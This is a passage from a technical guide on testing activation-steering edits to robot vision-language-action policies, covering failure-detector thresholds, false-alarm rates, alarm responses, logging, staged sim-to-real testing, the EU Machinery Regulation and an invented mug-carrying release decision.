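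A detector also needs a threshold. *SAFE* sets one with conformal prediction, which uses the scores of past successes to limit false alarms. In a simple version, the evaluator records the highest score from each of 99 successful rollouts and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of those 99 scores. A new successful rollout then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This guarantee assumes that the new rollout comes from the same conditions as the old ones (exchangeability).

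Steering breaks this assumption if the 99 rollouts were unsteered. If an edit raises the scores of healthy rollouts, it causes many false alarms, which people will notice. Lowering the scores is more dangerous, because the monitor stops raising alarms and seems to be working well.

One version of *SAFE* is especially sensitive to steering because it adds up its scores over the rollout. If a healthy rollout adds 0.1 per decision, its total after 100 decisions is 10. An edit that raises this to 0.25 brings the total to 25, which would exceed a threshold of 20 even though no single score is alarming. The threshold in *SAFE* also varies with time, so a robot steered towards "slow" is compared at each moment with successful rollouts that had got further with the task by then.

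Neither *SAFE* nor Podolinsky and colleagues tested thresholds on a policy with edited activations. The nearest evidence comes from testing thresholds on new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues repeated this test in 14 simulated runs with different tasks held out. They compared two conformal methods, including the one in *SAFE*, with a joint test that accepts a threshold only if it passes two statistical checks, one on false alarms and one on failures caught in time. If no threshold passes both, the joint test returns none. The table shows the results when they set the limit on false alarms at 20%.

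| Method | False alarms, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Failures caught in time, new tasks | Runs that met the 20% limit on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, fixed threshold | 19% | 37% | 62% | 3 of 14 |
| Conformal, as in *SAFE* | 18% | 31% | 47% | 3 of 14 |
| Joint test | 10% | 16% | 37% | 5 of 7 |

The joint test produced an acceptable threshold in only 7 of the 14 runs, and in none when the limit was 10%. Its false-alarm rate on new tasks was lower, but it also gave fewer timely warnings. Thresholds set on unsteered rollouts could fail as badly under steering as they did on new tasks, or worse, because the steering edit directly changes the activations that some detectors read. The evaluator should recalibrate on steered rollouts, and do so again whenever the edit or its strength changes.

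Failure detectors can raise the alarm too late even when the policy isn't steered. In the real-robot examples from *SAFE*, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. Podolinsky and colleagues trained their detector on the part of each failed rollout before the mistake, and counted only alarms that came no later than the mistake. On a real arm doing a new task, the detector caught 26% of failures in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%.

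### False alarms over a working day

A robot that makes a decision every 400 milliseconds makes 72,000 in an eight-hour day. If 0.1% of them trigger a false alarm, the robot stops 72 times, or about every seven minutes.

For a detector that judges whole rollouts, suppose each task takes 100 decisions, so the robot does 720 tasks a day, and that it fails at 5% of them. With the joint test's rates from Podolinsky and colleagues, the day would go like this:

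| | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 71 | 106 |
| Failures with a timely warning | 21 | 13 |
| Failures without one | 15 | 23 |

The share of alarms that are real follows from Bayes' rule:

share = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of rollouts that fail, D is the share of failures that the detector catches, and F is the share of successes that trigger an alarm. For familiar tasks, D is 0.581 and F is 0.104, so 23% of alarms are real, counting only timely warnings. For new tasks, 11% are real. Podolinsky and colleagues found that about 90% of alarms on familiar tasks were real, but failures made up 58% of their simulated rollouts. On a robot that rarely fails, a much smaller share of the same detector's alarms would be real, and an operator who sees three false alarms for every real one may start to ignore them.

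Keeping false alarms to one a day would require a rate below 1 in 684 successful rollouts. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 2,050 successful steered rollouts with no alarms, by the formula used earlier for collision rates.

Requiring two signals to agree reduces false alarms but also misses more failures. If a second, independent signal has a false-alarm rate of 5% and detects 80% of failures, the pair has a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% and detects 46% of failures, compared with 58% for the first signal alone. That may be acceptable for a warning that prompts a person to check the robot, but hard contact or a breach of clearance should each be enough to stop the arm.

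### What to do when an alarm sounds

The robot can stop, retreat, or continue without the edit. The safest response depends on the arm's position and what it is holding, so the evaluator has to choose one for each phase of the task.

After the edit is removed, the arm may still be too high, with a tilted mug or a loosened grip, in a position that the unsteered policy never reaches by itself. Tests of the unsteered policy from ordinary starting states are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave from there. In the microwave example, the arm also needs several seconds to come back down.

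Some systems avoid this problem by deciding whether to steer the robot before it moves. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) steer a policy by changing its instructions instead of its activations. A small model predicts from the first camera image whether steering will help, and the robot keeps the original instruction if the predicted benefit is too small. Jeong and colleagues set the cut-off using cases where steering had done harm, so that the chance of steering in such a case stays below a chosen limit. A similar check could decide whether to switch on an activation edit, but the paper provides no evidence about switching one off mid-task, such as while the robot is holding a mug in the air.

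To test that, the evaluator can save the simulator's state at every alarm and continue from it several times, with the edit on, the edit off, the arm stopped and the arm retreating. The evaluator should count collisions, drops and skipped steps in each continuation, as well as recording task success. The test has to include false alarms, because most responses will interrupt rollouts that were going well. Suppose removing the edit rescues half of the 21 failures with a timely warning but ruins a fifth of the 71 healthy rollouts with a false alarm. The robot then gains about 10 successes a day and loses 14, so the response lowers its success rate even though the detector works as measured. The same arithmetic applies to a system that adds a corrective edit in response to an alarm.

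Stopping is the better default when the robot is near a person or the cause is unknown, as long as the gripper keeps its hold and the load can safely stay where it is. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest choosing the response based on the predicted kind of failure, such as a missed grasp or a wrong destination. On new simulated tasks, the detector's three most likely kinds included the true one in only 56 to 60% of cases, averaged across kinds, so this method would often lead to a response meant for the wrong failure. They also demonstrate robots that paused, received a correction to their position and finished the task, but they don't report a success rate.

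The best-tested retreat is a guard that Pham and colleagues built for a wheeled robot. It blocks a forward step if depth data show less than 5 centimetres of clearance or if the same step has failed before. The robot then turns towards a clear heading, takes one step and hands control back to the policy. In tests of five agents on R2R-CE where walls stopped the robot, the guard removed 62 to 98% of collision steps and raised task success by 7 to 29 percentage points, mostly by freeing stuck robots. When robots could slide along walls, task success hardly changed, but more of the successful runs were free of collisions.

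About half of the collisions that remained with blocking walls (49 to 62%) happened during the escape step, when the robot met a boundary that the depth images didn't show. Escaping is harder for an arm, because its elbow and load sweep through space when it turns, while the simulated robots could turn on the spot without touching anything. Retracing the joint positions of the last second or two is a sensible first choice, as long as nothing has moved into the path and the load hasn't shifted. The guard also lets flagged steps through after three depth-based blocks in a row to avoid trapping the robot, but an arm working beside a person should stop instead.

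### What to log

Besides logging each edit, COAST recommends monitoring the policy's outputs, partly because the same kind of matrix that steers a policy towards success could steer it towards failure. The log should therefore contain the matrix itself, not just a label such as "success gate". For a stream of 1,024 numbers, the matrix takes about 4 megabytes. It only has to be stored once per version, with a checksum to show that the robot loaded the right one.

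For each decision, the log needs to include the time, the edit's version, layer, strength and measured size, the steered and unsteered commands, and the observer's estimate from before the edit. It also needs to include the clearance, force, gripper state and current step, any alarm, and what the robot did in response. All of these entries need timestamps from a common clock, because a difference of half a second can make an edit appear to start after the contact it caused.

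Storing activations as well takes little disk space. Podolinsky and colleagues summarise each decision in 6,144 numbers, or about 1.8 gigabytes for a day of 72,000 decisions. An evaluator can use these records to recalibrate a detector after a change of threshold or to replay the minutes before a dropped mug. A separate computer should write the log so that a crash in the policy's software doesn't erase the most important moments.

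## Moving to hardware and deciding on deployment

A steered policy that has passed its tests in simulation still needs testing on the robot arm. The evaluator can test it in stages, each giving the robot more chance to do harm, and start each stage only after the policy has met the limits set for the previous one.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Collisions, drops and skipped steps over hundreds of rollouts | Effects of real friction, camera images and delays |
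| Steered actions computed on the real robot but not executed | A disconnected hook, slow computation, a wrong first movement | Errors that build up, and anything that involves contact |
| Slow motion with soft objects | Drift, wrong objects, early release | Slips and impacts that depend on speed |
| Full speed without people | Braking distance, impact force, slips | Problems that people's movements cause |
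| Limited use | Unfamiliar objects, lighting and behaviour | Rare failures, until the robot has done thousands of tasks |

### How well simulation predicts results on a real arm

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares five VLAs in three simulators and on a real DROID arm, using nine matching tabletop tasks. The team ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts while changing the scene's appearance, its layout, the instruction or the objects. The table shows how well each simulator's ranking of the five policies matched the real ranking, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

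| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Instruction | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With only five policies, a random ranking would score 0.7 or more 12% of the time, so single cells are weak evidence. The averages are better evidence, and they suggest the choice of simulator matters a lot. On the real arm, new objects reduced performance the most, followed by new layouts. REALM reproduced that order, but in VLA-Arena new layouts reduced performance far more than new objects did.

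Lightly fine-tuning the policies on data from REALM raised REALM's average to 0.875. This complicates steering because fine-tuning produces a new checkpoint, so the simulated rollouts would test the edit in a different network from the one that will control the arm.

Reported correlations are higher for some newer simulators. *WorldComposer* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success for four policies on three tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review, cites 0.989 across eight policies for RoboWorld, which generates video of the robot's surroundings and uses a vision-language model to judge the result.

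These correlations compare different policies, which may differ widely in skill. An evaluator of steering compares several strengths of one edit in one policy, and that is harder. Suppose that a simulated success rate equals the real one plus a random error with standard deviation s, and that the real rates have standard deviation σ. The correlation is then

r = σ / √(σ² + s²)

If real success varies by 25 percentage points between policies, a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success implies a simulator error of about 11 points. With the same error, the simulator would reach a correlation of 0.40 across steering strengths whose real success varies by 5 points.

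A simulator that ranks policies well can still get their success rates wrong. In *GSWorld* (2025), two policies did worse in simulation than on the real arm in all eight comparisons, by 6 to 20 percentage points. Because the gap varies this much, it may not cancel out when the evaluator compares steered with unsteered rollouts, as a constant gap would.

Low scores in simulation can hide hazards. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) gave π0 five trials per task. The real robot grasped a box every time, but the simulated robot never did in any of four versions of the simulation. Tests in a simulation where the arm can't pick up the box would show no drops at any steering strength, even if the real robot would drop it.

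A plan can also succeed in simulation and fail on the robot. *SIMPACT* (2025), which uses a vision-language model to plan a robot's movements, found that simulation and reality agreed in 89% of cases. But this error occurred in 15% of cases in a pivoting task and 20% in a dough-shaping task. Both tasks depend on contact, as do most of the hazards of steering.

All these figures measure the task success of unsteered policies. It is unknown whether a simulator can predict how much an edit increases collisions. Simulation is therefore useful for rejecting edits and choosing which to try next. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) supports a similar use, since its simulator tracked the rise and fall of real success during training even where the absolute rates differed. The evaluator needs rollouts on the real arm to decide on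 release, and simulated rollouts can't always make up for a shortage of real ones. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that SureSim, a method that combines real and simulated rollouts, gained no precision from simulation when the paired real and simulated results correlated poorly.

### What unexecuted actions leave out

The evaluator can first let the unsteered policy control the real robot while a second pass computes the steered commands, as Häon and colleagues did in their speed test. This tests, at no extra risk, whether the edit works on real camera images and runs fast enough.

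However, the steered commands never affect what the camera sees next. The unsteered policy keeps the arm on its usual path, so the log shows only the mistakes steering would cause at individual steps, not the later mistakes that would follow from them.

The simple model from the microwave example shows how much this hides. The edit pushes the gripper up by 2 millimetres per step, and the policy corrects a fraction k of the extra height. Without execution, the extra height is always zero, and the log shows 2 millimetres at every step whatever k is. If the arm executes the commands for 30 steps, the result depends entirely on k:

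| Correction per step | Difference in the unexecuted log | Extra height after 30 executed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 mm | 1.0 cm |
| 5% | 2 mm | 3.1 cm |
| None | 2 mm | 6.0 cm |

With 3 centimetres of clearance, only the first of these arms gets the mug into the microwave.

The evaluator can partly remedy this by moving the arm by hand to 1, 2 and 4 centimetres above its usual path and computing the steered command at each height, still without executing it. In the model, the arm would settle at the height where the steered command stops pushing it further above that path. If the command still pushes upward at 4 centimetres, the edit isn't ready for the microwave. This test covers only the offsets the evaluator thought of, and nobody has reported trying it on a steered VLA.

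### From slow motion to limited use

In the slow stage, the arm should follow the same path at lower speed and finish each movement before the camera takes the next picture, so that the policy receives nearly the same images as at full speed. Steering towards "slow" or adding "slow" to the instruction would change the policy under test.

At a quarter of full speed, the arm has a sixteenth of the kinetic energy, which makes the test much safer. Accelerations also fall to a sixteenth, so the test can miss a weak grip. Suppose the fingers can hold a load of 5 newtons before a 0.4-kilogram mug slips. If the arm accelerates upward at 5 metres per second squared at full speed, the load is 0.4 × (9.8 + 5) = 5.9 newtons and the mug slips. At quarter speed, the load is only 4.0 newtons, so the mug does not slip.

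Soft copies of objects can also make a policy fail. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* found that new objects hurt performance on real arms the most, and a foam mug is new to a policy trained on china mugs. The copies should look like the real objects, and the evaluator should check that the unsteered policy can handle them. Otherwise, the evaluator may blame the edit for failures that the foam caused.

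The first full-speed rollouts should use the real objects behind a barrier, with the safety filter and monitor running as they will in deployment. Limited use can follow, with one task at one site and an operator beside the stop button. Rare problems will emerge slowly at this stage. At 720 tasks a day, a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks will occur about once every two weeks, and showing that the rate is below that level takes about six weeks without a failure.

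### Changes that require a new test

Test results apply to one combination of policy, edit, robot and task. Changing the policy checkpoint invalidates the most results, and all the test stages then need to be repeated. Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST with a version fine-tuned on DROID data. The largest changes in the neurons' top tokens almost all involved action tokens, while ordinary words changed only modestly. A neuron could therefore keep its label "high" while its effect on the motors changes, and checking the labels after an update would not reveal this.

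Small changes to the scene can matter as much. Grant and colleagues describe a fine-tuned policy that reliably put a can of soup in a basket until they moved the basket five centimetres, and then put the soup on the floor. This happened without steering, so a retest after a change of layout or task has to include unsteered rollouts for comparison.

Moving a camera changes every image the policy receives. It may also change how the policy computes its actions. For example, a lower fisheye camera made Makowski and colleagues' navigation policy write out its reasoning less often. A new gripper changes the images, the grip force and the clearance. In the microwave, fingers that reach 2 centimetres higher reduce the clearance from 3 centimetres to 1. After either change, the evaluator can start by checking the policy's actions without executing them, but has to repeat the hardware stages.

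A new steering strength needs its own test, even when it lies between two strengths that passed, because the edit's effects can change abruptly.

Two edits that each passed alone also need to be tested together. If each changes the residual stream by 10% of its length, the combined change is 14% when they are at right angles and 20% when they point the same way. A policy that breaks down at 12% would pass both single tests and fail the joint one. The edits can also interact without causing a breakdown. Suppose the robot drops its mug in 2% of unsteered rollouts, 4% with "high" and 5% with "slow". If the effects added up, the robot would drop the mug in 7% of rollouts with both edits. If it drops the mug in 15%, the interaction accounts for the other 8 points. Ten approved edits form 45 pairs, so approving a few combinations and blocking the rest in software is more practical than testing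 every pair.

### The text of the EU Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, whoever makes such a change may be legally responsible for it. The governing law will be Regulation 2023/1230, the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. Some documents still give the date as 14 January, an error corrected in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). According to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, manufacturers apply only the older Machinery Directive through 19 January and have no period in which they can choose between the two.

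Under Article 3(16), a change is a "substantial modification" if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone makes it, by physical or digital means, after the machine has come onto the market or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

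Under Article 18, whoever carries out a substantial modification counts as the manufacturer. That person has to ensure that the affected machine meets the Regulation, carry out the conformity assessment and declare conformity on their sole responsibility. Non-professional users who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who count as the manufacturer under Article 17 if their change might affect compliance at all.

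A separate rule concerns safety functions, which Article 3(4) defines as functions that serve a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Annex I requires a stricter assessment, involving a third party, for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and for such systems built into a machine. According to recital 55, this requirement doesn't cover software that cannot learn or evolve and only executes certain automated functions.

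Some general requirements in Annex III are also relevant to steering. A machine must not drop or eject a piece it holds, and it must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and works with varying autonomy, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space.

The Regulation excludes machinery specially designed and built for research and used temporarily in laboratories.

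In July 2026, the European Union took machinery out of the part of its AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise this gap on behalf of European trade unions and object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

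### Interpretation: does a steering edit fall under these rules?

The Regulation doesn't mention activation steering, and no court can have applied the Regulation yet. An edit is plausibly a modification "by digital means" because it changes how the machine's software controls the arm, even though it doesn't change the weights. If the manufacturer supplies the edit and covers it in the original risk assessment, it is a planned change and the manufacturer remains responsible.

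An edit that a factory adds itself is a harder case. If the edit raises the arm's path but the existing speed monitor and fences still control every risk, the fourth condition is probably not met, and the edit isn't a substantial modification. If the higher path brings the load near people's heads and the factory has to connect a new scanner to the safety controller, all four conditions are plausibly met and the factory takes on the manufacturer's duties.

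An edit could therefore fall outside the definition even though it increases a risk, for example if it makes the robot drop more mugs but requires no new guard or stability measure. Other duties may still apply, and the law firm Baker McKenzie reads the new definitions as requiring those who modify machinery to assess the risk. In practice the factory has to do this anyway, because it can't tell whether the conditions are met without a risk assessment.

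The rule on self-evolving safety functions is less likely to apply to an ordinary edit. Steering towards "high" serves the task, and if an independent filter provides the protection, neither the policy nor the edit performs a safety function. If the factory relies on a "careful" edit to keep the arm away from people, the edit plausibly serves a protective measure, but it is unclear whether it belongs to a self-evolving system. A fixed vector in a network with fixed weights doesn't learn during use, which suggests that it does not. However, a VLA is built with machine learning and does more than execute programmed functions, so recital 55 doesn't clearly exclude it. A steering controller that keeps learning on the robot would fit the wording much better.

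Research laboratories may not be exempt. Buying a standard industrial arm such as the UR5 for a laboratory does not obviously make it "specially designed and constructed for research purposes".

### An invented release decision

This example and its limits are invented. An arm carries mugs across a cluttered table to a tray, and its operator wants the mugs carried at a height of at least 20 centimetres. The operator can leave the policy unsteered, add "carry the mug high" to the instruction, clip the commands so that the gripper can't go below 20 centimetres between the grasp and the tray, or steer the policy towards "high".

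The edit has passed the earlier stages. The evaluator now runs each option 300 times at full speed without people, from matching starting positions, which takes about 20 hours at a minute per rollout. The limits were fixed before the first rollout:

| Result over 300 rollouts | Limit | Unsteered | Prompt | Clipping | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug reaches the tray | At least 270 | 285 | 284 | 279 | 276 |
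| Lifted mugs carried at 20 cm or higher | At least 95% | 14% | 32% | 99% | 96% |
| Hard contacts | 0 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Drops | At most 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Lifts before a firm grip | At most 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

No hard contacts in 300 rollouts puts the true rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and three drops put that rate below 2.6%.

The evaluator approves clipping for limited use and rejects steering. Steering did what the operator asked and avoided the clutter, so it would have passed a test that measured only height, task success and collisions. It failed because the robot dropped too many mugs and lifted too many before its grip was firm. The unsteered and prompted policies held on to their mugs but stayed low and hit things.

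The limit requires evidence that drops are rare, and eight drops in 300 are compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%. The evaluator doesn't have to prove that the edit caused the increase from two drops to eight, which might be chance. If no starting position led to a drop in both conditions, a gap at least this large would occur about 11% of the time even if the edit had no effect on drops.

The operator could try again with an edit that starts only after a sensor confirms the grip, but this new edit would need its own 300 rollouts. The operator should also limit the number of attempts in advance. An edit with a true drop rate of 3% would meet the limit on drops by luck about 2% of the time. If the operator tried ten such edits, the chance that at least one met it would be 18%.

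Clipping had an advantage here because height is easy to measure and limit from outside the model. If the operator had wanted the robot to hold mugs by the handle, no simple limit on the commands would have achieved that, and steering would have been a much stronger option.
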